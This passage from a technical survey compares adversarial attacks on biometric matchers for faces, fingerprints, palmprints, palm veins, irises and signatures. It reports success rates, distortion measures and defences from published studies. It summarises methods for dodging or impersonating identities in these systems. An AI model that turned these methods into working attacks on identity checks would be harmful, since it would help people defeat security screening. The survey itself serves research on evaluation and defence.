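| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87.5% | 18.71 dB | 0.819 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 91.0% | 28.18 dB | 0.979 |
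| FLUX.1 | 83.5% | 29.30 dB | 0.982 |

The two Stable Diffusion versions differ by 3.5 percentage points in success rate but by a factor of three in typical pixel error. FLUX.1 has the best PSNR and SSIM, but Ahmadieh and Karimian report that it produced rougher skin and more pixel noise than Stable Diffusion 2.1.

### When the face becomes someone else's

An impersonation attack is meant to fool the matcher while people still recognise the original person. An edit that redraws the jaw and eyes can make the face look like someone else's without leaving blurred edges or visible grain. PSNR, SSIM and FID do not measure whether someone who knows the person would still recognise them.

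Several parts of Ahmadieh and Karimian's Adv-TGD make the picture look more like the target. The attack guides the redrawing with a language model's description of the target's face. They say the jawline, eye shape and skin texture gradually come to match the target. Like DiffAttack, Adv-TGD also penalises similarity to the source in the matchers' embeddings. Removing this penalty lowered success from 91.0% to 84.6% on the CelebA-HQ subset, so some of the attack's strength appears to come from moving the image away from the source identity.

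An officer who compares an altered passport photograph with the traveller may notice that the faces differ, even if the photograph looks natural. If no person supervises the face matcher, the changed appearance may not stop the attack, but the attack is then close to submitting a photograph of the target.

Evaluators could test for this by showing people the altered face beside other photographs of the source and the target, and asking whom it shows. They could also report the score between the altered face and another photograph of the source, using a matcher that the attack didn't use. Huang's results suggest that such a requirement would be hard to meet. AdvFaceGAN's final version matched the target in 70.6% of cases on FaceNet, but it matched both the target and the source in only 43.9%, even though its training rewarded similarity to both.

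## Fingerprints, palmprints and irises: distortion in images made of fine texture

A face photograph contains large smooth areas, but a fingerprint, palmprint or iris image consists almost entirely of lines and fine texture. Shifting that texture by a pixel or two changes many pixel values but may not affect recognition, while adding a few dark pixels in the right place can change the features the matcher extracts.

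Most traditional fingerprint matchers look for minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. They record the position and direction of each point and count how many points line up between two prints. Newer matchers such as DeepPrint compute an embedding from the ridge pattern. Palmprint matchers use the palm's few long lines, shorter wrinkles and fine ridges, and how these are arranged.

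Iris software unrolls the ring around the pupil into a rectangle and applies filters that respond to light and dark patterns. It turns each filter response into bits, which together form an iris code. The matcher then computes the Hamming distance between two codes, the share of bits that differ. A low distance means a match, so an attacker tries to raise it to avoid being recognized or lower it to impersonate someone else.

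### Pixel error and ridge points

Suppose a fingerprint scan measures 416 by 560 pixels, its ridges repeat every 9 pixels, and brightness varies smoothly between 28 and 228. The table compares three changes to this print.

| Change | PSNR | Effect on the ridge points |
|---|---|---|
| Whole print moves sideways by 1 pixel | 14.4 dB | None, because all points move together |
| Whole print moves by half a ridge spacing | 5.1 dB | None |
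| 20 pixels in one gap darken by 200, joining two ridges | 42.8 dB | Two false branchings appear |

If the regular ridges moved by a full spacing, they would line up with the originals again and PSNR would rise, even though the print had moved further. PSNR therefore measures how well two sets of ridges overlap, not whether the points still form the same pattern.

PSNR can also be a poor guide to how much an iris code changes. Brightening every pixel by 30 gives a PSNR of 18.6 dB but leaves the code unchanged if the filters ignore uniform brightness and no pixel reaches the maximum value. But a faint change can flip a bit if the filter response was already close to the threshold between 0 and 1.

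### How far ridge points can move

Grosz, Paulter and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Evaluation of Fingerprint Matchers*, measured how much change to the points themselves a matcher tolerates. "White-box" here means that they tested the comparison step separately from the scanner and the software that finds the points. They generated synthetic fingerprints, for which the true position of every point is known, and altered the lists of points directly. They then used two commercial matchers and the open-source SourceAFIS to compare the altered lists with the originals.

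The measure was the true accept rate (TAR) at a false accept rate of 0.01%. The TAR is the share of same-finger comparisons that the matcher accepts. For a dodging attack, the success rate is 100% minus the TAR.

| Change to the list of points | Level at which the TAR falls |
|---|---|
| Random shift and rotation of each point | Steep fall at a shift of about 15 to 20 pixels |
| Removal of true points | Steep fall at about 80% to 85% removed |
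| Addition of false points | No fall on the commercial matchers; a fall on SourceAFIS only above 200% added |
| All three together | Near 0% at a 10-pixel shift, 40% removed and 100% added |
| Smooth warping of the whole print | Gradual fall as the warp grows |

Each of the three changes alone left the TAR above 95% at the level where combining them brought it close to zero. An attack that slightly moves some points, hides others and adds false ones may therefore succeed with much smaller changes than one that only moves points. The two false branchings in the hypothetical example would probably have little effect on a commercial matcher.

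The 15-to-20-pixel figure also includes some rotation, because Grosz and colleagues rotated the points more as they moved them further. Software that locates points in real prints misplaces them by about 4 pixels on average and misses about a fifth of them, so matchers have to tolerate errors of that size in ordinary use. Warping lowered genuine scores the most at realistic levels, probably because it changes the distances between points across the whole print.

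These experiments changed lists of coordinates without producing altered images, so they have no PSNR or SSIM values. They show how far an attack on the image has to move the ridges.

### AdvBiom's moved and warped ridges

Deb and colleagues built the fingerprint version of AdvBiom on these findings. The attack has two stages, and both change the image.

In the first stage, a network maps the print's ridge points, and the software moves each one 20 pixels in a random direction. The 20 pixels are the sum of the horizontal and vertical movement, so the straight-line distance is between 14 and 20 pixels, about where Grosz's matchers began to fail. A second network then redraws the print with the ridge points in their new places. In the second stage, another network picks 16 control points and smoothly warps the picture around them. The warps follow a model learned from 320 videos of real fingers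 pressed and twisted against a scanner.

The training objective penalizes the mean absolute pixel change in both the redrawn print and the warped one. Even a harmless one-pixel shift of the whole print counts as a large change by this measure, so the penalty partly discourages the kind of change that the attack needs. A discriminator separately pushes the result towards realistic fingerprints.

Deb and colleagues tested the attack on two NIST fingerprint collections, SD4 and SD14, and one from the FVC 2004 competition. The table gives the TAR (%) at a FAR of 0.01%, so lower numbers mean more successful dodging.

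| Collection and matcher | Unaltered | DeepFool | PGD | AdvBiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD4, VeriFinger | 99.05 | 95.00 | 97.60 | 56.25 |
| SD4, Innovatrics | 97.00 | 92.65 | 94.75 | 41.35 |
| SD4, DeepPrint | 94.55 | 30.40 | 68.75 | 46.35 |
| SD14, VeriFinger | 99.42 | 95.00 | 97.60 | 37.67 |
| SD14, Innovatrics | 98.24 | 91.32 | 94.01 | 25.69 |
| SD14, DeepPrint | 96.52 | 31.44 | 64.28 | 69.42 |
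| FVC 2004, VeriFinger | 94.89 | 86.92 | 92.69 | 22.31 |
| FVC 2004, Innovatrics | 94.15 | 82.32 | 88.75 | 5.52 |
| FVC 2004, DeepPrint | 75.36 | 6.87 | 27.39 | 20.62 |

AdvBiom does far more damage than noise on the two commercial matchers, VeriFinger and Innovatrics. On DeepPrint, DeepFool's noise does more damage than AdvBiom in all three collections. The DeepPrint comparison favours noise, because the noise attacks had full access to DeepPrint while AdvBiom used no matcher. Deb and colleagues attribute DeepPrint's weakness to its reliance on texture, which noise disturbs.

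The VeriFinger results for noise may be unreliable. For each of the four noise attacks in the study, the TAR is exactly the same on SD4 (2,000 pairs) as on SD14 (27,000 pairs). Two separate tests would almost never agree so closely, so one set of results may be a copying error.

### Scores that replace SSIM

Deb and colleagues do not report SSIM for fingerprints. They argue that it is unsuitable because it measures local changes in structure, while a warp changes the structure everywhere. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to the half of their paper on faces, where they counted a low SSIM against the landmark-warping attack GFLM.

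They use two other scores for fingerprints. Fingerprintness runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how closely an image resembles a fingerprint pattern. NFIQ 2.0, a standard quality score, runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is the best.

| Measure on SD4 | Noise attacks | AdvBiom |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFinger TAR (99.05% unaltered) | 95.00–98.30% | 56.25% |
| Fingerprintness | Little changed | Mean 0.86 |
| NFIQ 2.0 | Little changed | Described as high, with no average given |

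Like FID, these two scores don't compare the altered print with its original, so a clean print from a different finger would do well on both. A mean fingerprintness of 0.86 suggests that the altered prints still look like fingerprints, but it can't show whether an examiner would see the same finger.

A better measure of a warp would be how far each part of the ridge pattern moved, in pixels, and how many points vanished or appeared. An evaluator could also undo the warp and compute PSNR on the aligned prints, which would separate movement from redrawing. AdvBiom's 20 pixels cover only the first stage, and the paper reports only one setting, so it doesn't show how success varies with movement.

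### Noise shaped like ridges

An attack can also leave the real ridges in place and add a faint false pattern over them. *Hierarchical Perceptual Noise Injection for Social Media Fingerprint Privacy Protection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) does this with FingerSafe, a dodging tool for people whose fingertips are visible in photographs they post online.

FingerSafe adds two terms to an ordinary attack objective. One rewards changes to the orientation field, a map of the ridge direction at every pixel. The other penalizes added local contrast, based on a model of how cells in the eye and brain respond to contrast, and gives more weight to areas likely to attract attention. All the methods in the table have a hard L∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table shows the percentage of same-finger pairs that the matcher accepts.

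| Matcher | Unaltered | PGD | FingerSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 network | 91.17 | 3.48 | 0.00 |
| ResNet50 after the MHS ridge filter | 93.03 | 68.28 | 5.85 |
| ResNet50 after the HG ridge filter | 88.06 | 82.90 | 4.60 |
| ResNet50 after the Frangi filter | 89.43 | 22.01 | 6.59 |
| Ridge-point matching after the MHS filter | 89.63 | 70.73 | 4.88 |

The attack software used a ResNet50 network without any ridge filter. PGD evades that network almost every time, but it nearly stops working when the HG filter is applied to the image first. Such filters keep ridges and remove other detail, including most of PGD's noise. FingerSafe's noise looks like ridges, so the filters keep it. Both attacks have the same pixel budget, so the budget doesn't reflect this difference.

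Li and colleagues asked 55 people to rate how natural the pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 7, at four L∞ budgets. When protection exceeded 85%, FingerSafe's pictures looked more natural than those of the best competing method, averaging 2.98 against 1.87, but still rated below the middle of the scale. It is harder to judge how much each added term contributes, because the paper gives the weights as 100 and 500 in one place and reverses them in another.

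The protection also weakened on real photographs. Li and colleagues uploaded protected pictures to Twitter and Facebook, downloaded them and tried to identify their owners. Identification on Facebook fell from 80.00% to 11.25% with the MHS filter, but from 93.75% to only 36.25% without a filter.

### Palmprints: a cross that breaks the lines

In *CAAP*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked palmprint recognition with a visible patch. They trained one patch for reuse on many palms and tested it on three collections: Tongji (12,000 images of 600 palms), IITD (2,300 images of 460 palms) and their own AISEC (1,040 smartphone images of 52 palms). All images are greyscale crops of 128 by 128 pixels.

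The default patch is a cross made of two bars, each 40 pixels long and 10 wide. It covers 700 pixels, or 4.3% of the crop, close to the 729 pixels of the square patch in the comparison. Limiting the patch's area is an L0 budget, which at the default size guarantees a PSNR of only 13.7 dB.

Shape mattered a great deal at nearly equal area. The table gives dodging success on IITD for three networks designed for palmprints.

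| Network | Square patch | Cross-shaped patch |
|---|---|---|
| CompNet | 67.09% | 92.98% |
| CCNet | 31.65% | 79.48% |
| CO3Net | 63.63% | 87.39% |

Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that lines and texture identify a palm, and a long, thin shape crosses more of the lines and interrupts texture over a wider area than a compact square. The L0 norm is nearly the same for both shapes, and PSNR would be similar if they changed their pixels by similar amounts, so neither would predict the gap.

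Across four general networks and the three palmprint networks, dodging success averaged 98.48% on Tongji, 91.60% on IITD and 92.91% on AISEC. Impersonation results varied far more. On AISEC, the patch succeeded in 83.79% to 100% of cases on the palmprint networks but in less than 9% on the general ones. Every impersonation test used the same target identity, so some of this variation may depend on that palm.

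The networks assign each image to an identity from a fixed list, so no threshold or FAR applies. Liu and colleagues write that they divided the people into separate training and test groups, but such a network can't identify someone who wasn't in its training data. They may instead have divided each palm's images between training and testing.

Their physical tests used a generous definition of success. For each type of attack, they photographed each of ten people 20 times with a printed patch, and counted the attack on a person as successful if at least one of the 20 pictures misled the network. If each picture had an independent 10% chance of success, the attack would count as successful for 88% of people on average.

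### Why some regularisation helped

The CAAP objective adds an identity term and two penalties to the attack loss. The visual-consistency penalty combines the squared pixel change with an SSIM-based loss. The smoothness penalty, total variation, sums the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels in the patch, so it is zero for a flat grey patch and large for a speckled one.

Liu and colleagues varied one weight at a time on Tongji. They shortened the cross to 30 pixels because the success rate at the default size was too close to 100% to show differences. The success rate, averaged over the three palmprint networks, changed as follows.

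| Penalty | Weight with the highest mean ASR | Heavier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Visual consistency | 4 × 10⁻³ | Uneven results with clear drops |
| Smoothness | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Uneven results with occasional collapses, mostly on CO3Net |

A heavier smoothness penalty can never strengthen an attack on a single image if the search is exact, so the rise in success at light weights must have another cause. The most likely cause is that the patch has to work on palms it was not trained on. Without a penalty, the search can fit tiny speckles to the training palms, and these may do nothing on a new palm. The software also moves, turns and resizes the patch for each palm, which blurs fine speckle but preserves broader shapes. A light penalty would then remove detail that contributes little on new palms.

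The visual-consistency penalty may help in a similar way. It also affects the module that sets the position, size and contrast of the patch on each palm. Adding this module to a basic version of the attack raised its success rate from 35.79% to 89.52% on CompNet and from 63.79% to 97.43% on CCNet. A light penalty might keep the module's settings within a range that also works on new palms, although no experiment isolates this effect.

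Weighting either penalty too heavily makes the attack ineffective. A heavy smoothness penalty flattens the fine contrasts that compete with the palm's own texture. A heavy visual penalty makes the patch look more like the skin it covers, and a patch identical to the skin would not change the image.

The exact best values are less certain than the general pattern. A 30-by-30 patch of random pixels has a total variation of about 580, so at a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵ the total variation term adds only about 0.01 to the objective. A term that small probably matters only once the patch misleads the network on most training palms and the attack loss is near zero. The uneven results at heavier weights also suggest that chance differences between runs are large, and the description of the sweeps mentions no repeated runs.

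Liu and colleagues evaluate their attack by its success rate, so the sweep shows how the visual penalty affects success but not how much it reduces visible change. Reporting PSNR or SSIM over the patch area at each weight would show the trade-off between the two.

### Palm veins: removing the perturbation

Palm-vein scanners use near-infrared light, which blood absorbs more than the surrounding tissue does, so veins appear as dark lines. *MsMemoryGAN* (Qin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes software that tries to clean attacked vein images before recognition. The software learns a set of typical patterns from unaltered images and rebuilds each new image from a few of them. Veins survive because they resemble the stored patterns, while an unfamiliar perturbation mostly disappears.

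The table shows the share of images recognised correctly in a collection from Tongji University. The minimum PSNR assumes that the L∞ budgets refer to pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Recognition network | Budget | Minimum PSNR | Unaltered | After PGD | After PGD and cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinTransformer v2 | 0.010 | 40.0 dB | 99.7% | 35.3% | 98.1% |
| SwinTransformer v2 | 0.015 | 36.5 dB | 99.7% | 10.2% | 97.8% |
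| ViT | 0.015 | 36.5 dB | 97.3% | 31.8% | 90.6% |
| Res2Net50 | 0.015 | 36.5 dB | 97.8% | 75.2% | 93.3% |
| PV-CNN | 0.030 | 30.5 dB | 99.8% | 89.9% | 98.4% |
| PV-CNN | 0.050 | 26.0 dB | 99.8% | 74.0% | 97.7% |

PV-CNN, which was designed for palm veins, appears to resist a perturbation more than three times as large as the one that defeats SwinTransformer, but the PGD runs against it may have been weak. On five of the eight networks, including PV-CNN, one-step FGSM did more damage than PGD at the same perturbation limit. On FV-CNN, accuracy fell to 14.9% under FGSM but only to 78.6% under PGD. A well-tuned multi-step attack should do at least as much damage as a single step, so PGD probably had too few steps or steps that were too small.

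Cleaning an attacked image can also remove details that identify a person. PV-CNN still recognised 89.9% of images attacked with PGD at a budget of 0.03, but only 76.4% after they were cleaned with an older method, DefenseGAN, so cleaning did more harm than the attack. Rebuilding an image from learned patterns can remove fine vessels as easily as noise, and a score for how natural the result looks would not reveal the loss.

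Qin and colleagues aimed these attacks only at the recognition networks, so their results, like those for Mahmoudifar's filters, don't cover attacks designed to survive the cleaning.

### Iris codes: results from 2019

Gradient-based attacks can't work directly on a standard iris system, because turning filter responses into bits leaves no gradient to follow. Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples to Fool Iris Recognition Systems*, trained a neural network to imitate the conventional software OSIRIS, with an error rate below 2%. They attacked this substitute with repeated small steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, and tested 3,040 iris images from 231 people.

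Their matching threshold was a Hamming distance of 0.32, for which they cite a false match rate of about 1 in a million. A dodging attack stopped once the distance rose above 0.32. An impersonation attack continued until the distance to the target fell to 0.25, which left a margin below the threshold.

In their paper, ε is the size of one step, not a limit on the total perturbation. The next table shows their results as the step size decreases, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

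| Step size | Dodging: mean steps | Dodging: estimated PSNR | Impersonation: mean steps | Impersonation: estimated PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.1 | 25.0 dB | 2.7 | 22.9 dB |
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 30.2 dB | 6.1 | 26.8 dB |
| 0.005 | 6.4 | 31.9 dB | 11.0 | 28.1 dB |
| 0.001 | 27.2 | 33.6 dB | 49.8 | 29.3 dB |
| 0.0001 | 263.8 | 34.0 dB | 486.3 | 29.6 dB |

The PSNR columns are estimates because the published distances do not fit the published formula, which divides the L2 norm by the number of iris pixels. Under that formula, the distance for a step size of 0.03 would imply a typical change of about half the brightness range, but two such steps can change a pixel by at most 0.06. The distances make sense as mean squared changes, so the estimates are calculated on that basis.

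Smaller steps reduce distortion because the attack overshoots the threshold less and can reverse changes that turn out not to help. Most of the benefit comes before the step size reaches 0.001. Reducing it another tenfold takes about ten times as many steps and gains only 0.3 or 0.4 dB.

Knowing which part of the code the matcher compares makes a larger difference. Soleymani and colleagues also tested a matcher that compares only 1,024 bits at randomly chosen positions. For dodging with a step size of 0.001, the estimated PSNR was 37.0 dB when the attacker knew the positions and 29.9 dB when the attacker did not and had to disturb the whole code.

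Soleymani and colleagues report success rates for each step size and each limit on the number of steps. The step size multiplied by the step limit is the largest possible change to a pixel, which is an L∞ budget. The following curve groups their results by this budget. Each range covers the different step sizes that give the same budget.

| Budget (0–1 scale) | Minimum PSNR | Dodging ASR | Impersonation ASR |
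|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34.0 dB | 2–5% | 2–4% |
| 0.04 | 28.0 dB | 39–46% | 30–39% |
| 0.05 | 26.0 dB | 50–58% | 36–50% |
| 0.06 | 24.4 dB | 69–74% | 61–62% |
| 0.10 | 20.0 dB | 91–98% | 83–95% |

The attack's success depends mainly on the budget. At a budget of 0.10, an attack with ten steps of 0.01 dodges the matcher in 91.2% of cases, and one with 100 steps of 0.001 does so in 98.1%. The paper's reported sharp drop in success for small steps occurs mostly because the attack ran out of steps before changing the image enough.

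The success rates and the average step counts are inconsistent. With a step size of 0.0001, dodging took 264 steps on average, but only 12.3% of attempts succeeded within 300 steps. The two sets of results probably come from different images or different stopping rules, so the PSNR estimates should not be paired with the success rates.

Half of the dodging attempts succeed at a budget of about 0.05, or 13 brightness levels. In the RobFR benchmark, attacks on undefended face matchers needed only 1 to 2 levels. Iris codes may be harder to disturb, since about a third of the bits have to change, but the tests differ too much in method to settle this.

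The iris results also don't show whether the altered images would fool OSIRIS, the original software. As Soleymani and colleagues describe the comparison, the substitute network computed the code of each altered image, and OSIRIS computed only the code on file. The substitute imitates OSIRIS well on ordinary irises, but an attack may exploit images on which the two disagree. Running the altered images through OSIRIS would test this. The attack changed the unrolled rectangle, so its PSNR measures distortion in that rectangle and not in a photograph of an eye.

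## Handwritten signatures and gait silhouettes: distortion on blank backgrounds

A scanned signature is mostly empty paper, and a gait silhouette is a white figure on a black background, so both lack the texture that can hide small changes in fingerprint and iris images. Faint noise therefore stands out. But a plainly visible mark can still have a high PSNR, because the empty area lowers the average error over the whole image.

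### Marks on an empty page

Suppose a greyscale signature image measures 150 by 220 pixels and ink covers 5% of it.

| Change | PSNR over the whole image |
|---|---|
| A stray dot of 3 × 3 pixels, 200 levels darker than the paper | 37.8 dB |
| 8 added or subtracted at random everywhere, then clipped at white | 32.9 dB |
| An extra pen stroke of 3 × 20 pixels, 200 levels darker than the paper | 29.5 dB |
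| All the ink lightened by 40 levels | 29.1 dB |

The dot is easy to see but has the highest PSNR, because PSNR averages its error over 33,000 pixels. The last change would have a PSNR of 16.1 dB if measured over the ink alone, 13 dB lower than over the whole image.

A clerk could notice random noise on the blank background of a signature without seeing the original, because people expect blank paper to be one even shade. Noise in a face photograph is harder to recognize as an alteration, because the viewer doesn't know how grainy the original was.

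SSIM is more sensitive to this noise, but its value depends on whether the paper is stored as white or black. In a blank white window, the clipped noise lowers SSIM to 0.79. If the software first inverts the image, as many signature systems do, PSNR stays the same but SSIM falls to 0.23, because its brightness ratio is very sensitive to small changes near black.

### Signature attacks in 2019

In *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019) attacked systems that verify a signature from its image, without data on the pen's movement. They used four datasets with 350 signers in total: MCYT-75, CEDAR, GPDS-160 and the Brazilian PUC-PR set. They resized every image to 150 by 220 pixels, inverted it and set the background pixels to zero.

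The image features came from either SigNet, a neural network, or CLBP, a handcrafted method that compares each pixel with its neighbours and counts the resulting patterns. A separate classifier for each enrolled signer, with a linear or curved decision boundary, then scored the features. It was trained on five of that signer's genuine signatures and five from each of the other signers. With the threshold set so that false accepts and false rejects were equally common, the error rate on skilled forgeries was 5% to 12% for SigNet and 20% to 28% for CLBP.

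In the dodging tests, the attacker altered a genuine signature so that the system rejected it. In the impersonation tests, the attacker started from either a random forgery, which is another person's ordinary signature, or a skilled forgery, which imitates the target's signature. The systems had judged all the signatures correctly before the attack.

Two of the four attacks, C&W and FGM, need gradients. C&W searches for a small L2 change, and FGM is a one-step attack like FGSM but with an L2 budget. The other two, a decision-based attack and an annealing attack, also work on CLBP, which has no useful gradient. The decision-based attack starts from an image that already gets the desired decision and moves it towards the original for as long as the decision holds. The annealing attack tries random changes.

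The table gives success rates and mean RMSE for the linear SigNet system when the attacker knows everything about it. The decibel values are conversions of the mean RMSE over successful attacks.

| Attack | Genuine signature rejected | Random forgery accepted | Skilled forgery accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 100%, RMSE 1.35 (45.5 dB) | 96.55%, RMSE 6.07 (32.5 dB) | 99.42%, RMSE 3.19 (38.1 dB) |
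| FGM | 99.42%, RMSE 4.04 (36.0 dB) | 1.15%, RMSE 4.11 (35.9 dB) | 28.90%, RMSE 4.20 (35.7 dB) |
| Annealing | 98.83%, RMSE 5.69 (33.0 dB) | 0% | 2.31%, RMSE 3.61 (37.0 dB) |
| Decision-based | 100%, RMSE 3.27 (37.8 dB) | 0% | 3.47%, RMSE 1.34 (45.6 dB) |

With C&W, getting a random forgery accepted took 4.5 times as much noise (13 dB more) as getting a genuine signature rejected. In the RobFR tests on faces, by contrast, impersonation usually took less change than dodging. The signature classifiers may explain the difference. Each is trained on only five genuine signatures and many more from other people, so it may accept only a small range of images. A skilled forgery starts closer to that range and needs about half as much noise as a random one.

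FGM's RMSE mainly reflects the perturbation size set in advance, not how much noise the attack needed. Hafemann and colleagues set the L2 norm to 1,000, which is an RMSE of 5.5 on an image of this size. The successful images average 4.0 to 4.2, so clipping removed a little under half of the squared change, as expected on a background of zeros, where it cancels every decrease in pixel value.

Hafemann and colleagues report that the noise was often visible, especially in accepted forgeries. They contrast their results with an RMSE of 0.004 for C&W on ImageNet photographs and conclude that signatures need far more noise. But C&W works on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, where 0.004 is about one brightness level. If the ImageNet figure uses that scale, getting a genuine signature rejected takes only slightly more noise than fooling an ImageNet classifier, and getting a random forgery accepted takes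 about six times as much.

The decision-based attack made CLBP with a curved decision boundary reject every genuine signature at an unusually small mean RMSE of about 10⁻⁹, a PSNR of roughly 228 dB. The blank background probably explains this. CLBP compares the brightness of each pixel with that of its neighbours, and in a flat area the smallest difference can change the result of that comparison. Hafemann and colleagues ran these attacks on unrounded pixel values, and saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the change.

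### Annealing with a penalty on the noise

Simulated annealing is a search method that sometimes accepts a worse result so that it doesn't get stuck early on. Here, each step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels. The software computes an energy and tries to lower it:

energy = score + 0.001 · ‖δ‖₂

The search always keeps a step that lowers the energy. It also keeps about 95% of the steps that raise the energy at the start, and fewer than 5% by the end. It stops after 1,000 steps or as soon as the attack succeeds. The published formula suits dodging, where the score has to fall, but for impersonation the sign of the score must be reversed.

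Other researchers had earlier used annealing to lower the score alone. Hafemann and colleagues found they had to add the L2 penalty to keep the image close to the original. They don't publish a run without the penalty, but the need for it is clear. Many random steps barely affect the score, so without a penalty the search has no basis for rejecting the noise they add.

The penalty was still too weak to keep the noise low. For an image of 33,000 pixels, an RMSE of 1 equals an L2 norm of 182 and adds 0.18 to the energy. In one published example, a genuine signature's score fell by 0.75, from 0.13 above the threshold to 0.62 below it, at an RMSE of 7.66. That much noise adds a penalty of 1.39, so the successful image had a higher energy than the untouched signature, even though the search was meant to minimize energy. The attack apparently succeeded because the search accepts many steps that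 raise the energy early on and stops once the system rejects the signature.

Random steps are also inefficient. Annealing needed more than four times the RMSE of C&W for dodging, and it never made SigNet accept a random forgery.

### Adversarial training raises the noise, not the failure rate

Hafemann and colleagues then tested two forms of adversarial training on SigNet. Ensemble training adds images from one-step attacks on several networks to the training data. The Madry defence trains on the most damaging changes it can find within an L2 budget of 2. Larger budgets made the network less accurate. The table shows results for the C&W attack on the linear system, again with an attacker who has full knowledge.

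| Training | Genuine signature rejected | Random forgery accepted | Skilled forgery accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100%, RMSE 1.31 | 98.85%, RMSE 5.98 | 100%, RMSE 2.99 |
| Ensemble | 100%, RMSE 1.35 | 93.10%, RMSE 8.61 | 100%, RMSE 4.71 |
| Madry | 100%, RMSE 3.19 | 98.28%, RMSE 10.81 | 100%, RMSE 6.18 |

(The standard results differ slightly from those in the previous table, probably because the sets of signatures differ.)

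The Madry defence barely changed the attacks' success rates, but dodging required 2.4 times as much noise, and passing off a random forgery required 1.8 times as much. For random forgeries, the peak signal-to-noise ratio fell from about 32.6 to 27.5 dB, which corresponds to an RMSE of 10.81. Noise at that level should be easy to see on blank paper, so the defence helps most where a person checks the image.

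The same defence raised FGM's success rate with skilled forgeries from 40.80% to 48.85%. This may be partly because clipping removed less of the perturbation. The mean RMSE of the successful images rose from 4.21 to 4.90, although the budget was unchanged.

### Wiping the background clean

Signature images, unlike face photographs, can be defended by removing the background. Otsu's method finds the brightness threshold that best separates ink from paper, and the software then blanks every pixel on the paper side. Hafemann and colleagues applied this defence to images they had already attacked. The table shows how many of the C&W attacks on the linear system still worked.

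| Goal | Standard SigNet: before | After | Madry-trained SigNet: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine signature rejected | 100% | 18.39% | 100% | 77.01% |
| Random forgery accepted | 98.85% | 0% | 98.28% | 45.40% |
| Skilled forgery accepted | 100% | 12.07% | 100% | 77.01% |

On the standard network, much of the attack evidently depended on faint marks that the cleaning removed. Annealing did even worse, and its dodging rate fell from 96.55% to 0.57%. FGM kept 88.51% of its dodging success. Hafemann and colleagues suggest that gradient attacks make larger changes to fewer pixels, and that these changes can exceed the cleaning threshold.

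Adversarial training works poorly with background removal because it forces the attacker to make larger changes, which are more likely to survive the removal. With background removal in place, the standard network accepted none of the altered random forgeries, while the adversarially trained network accepted almost half.

Like the attacks used to test filters on faces, these attacks were not designed to survive the cleaning. Hafemann and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the cleaning could use only changes above the threshold. If the system wipes the background before matching, a PSNR measured on the submitted file includes noise that never reaches the matcher.

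### When only a few attacks succeed

In the first table of results, the decision-based attack on skilled forgeries has a lower RMSE (1.34) than C&W (3.19) only because its average covers the 3.47% of forgeries on which it succeeded, about six images.

Success rate and mean distortion also fall together when the attacker knows less. In one test, the attacker had to train a substitute for SigNet on different signers. C&W's success rate with skilled forgeries fell from 100% to 2.30%, or about four images, and the mean RMSE fell from 2.99 to 2.43. Hafemann and colleagues attribute such results to a few forgeries that were already close to being accepted.

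C&W's small changes also transferred badly for dodging. With the substitute network, C&W succeeded 6.90% of the time, compared with 60.34% for the noisier FGM. No attack got a random forgery accepted.

All these attacks alter digital files. Printing noise over a real signature can only add ink. In early trials, Hafemann and colleagues needed an RMSE about 50% higher under that restriction, which lowers PSNR by 3.5 dB.

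### Later signature attacks

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A White-Box False Positive Adversarial Attack Method*, also note that noise stands out on the clean background of a signature. They attacked a network that compares two signatures directly. This network is different from the one in the 2019 study, though both are called SigNet.

The attack starts from a forgery and adjusts it until the network accepts it. Its objective combines four terms: the distance between the embeddings, the sum of absolute pixel changes, the difference in writing style, and the roughness of the image. The attack succeeded on 99.71% of the CEDAR pairs and 82.93% of the pairs from BHSig260-B, a collection of Bengali signatures. Without the style term, the rates fell to 92.32% and 65.02%.

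Guo and colleagues report that FGSM, PGD, C&W and several related attacks got no forgeries accepted, except for a few when they added the style term to PGD. This conflicts with C&W's success in 2019, probably because of the attack settings more than any property of signatures. They ran C&W with fixed weights instead of searching for one. In one of the PGD dodging tests, a budget of 0.3 did worse than one of 0.05, so the searches were evidently not finding the best images.

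To study the penalty, they varied one weight at a time on 50 samples from each collection. A heavier weight on pixel changes reduced the perturbation but could also lower the success rate. They don't report PSNR, so their images can't be compared with those of Hafemann and colleagues on that metric.

In *Deep Generative Attacks and Countermeasures for Data-Driven Offline Signature Verification*, Ngo, Kumar and Cao (2023) used image generators to produce variations of skilled forgeries. They found that the verification systems accepted generated images with lower SSIM more often, with a correlation of −0.864.

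SSIM here compares the generated image with the forgery it came from, not with the genuine signature. A low value shows only that the image is unlike the forgery, so this may not be the usual trade-off between distortion and success. Ngo and colleagues infer that images with low SSIM lie closer to genuine signatures. But in another of their tests, the systems also accepted more than 30% of images made of random black and white pixels. This suggests instead that the classifiers, which had learned to tell genuine signatures from human forgeries, had no reliable response to anything else.

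The SSIM values suggest that the successful images looked odd. One generator's images averaged about 0.11. If both images in a comparison were blank over most of the page, those areas would score 1 and the average could not be that low. The generated images probably had marks all over the background, which a clerk would notice. Retraining with generated signatures as examples of forgeries brought the false accept rate for such images below 1%.

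### Why gait attacks replace whole frames

A gait system usually converts each video frame into a white silhouette of the walker on a black background, and a matcher compares sequences of these silhouettes. In a black-and-white image, a pixel can only stay the same or flip, so PSNR depends only on the share of pixels that flip. If 1% of pixels flip, PSNR is 20 dB. In a frame of 64 by 44 pixels, making the walker one pixel wider along an outline of 150 pixels gives a PSNR of only 12.7 dB, although most people would not notice the change.

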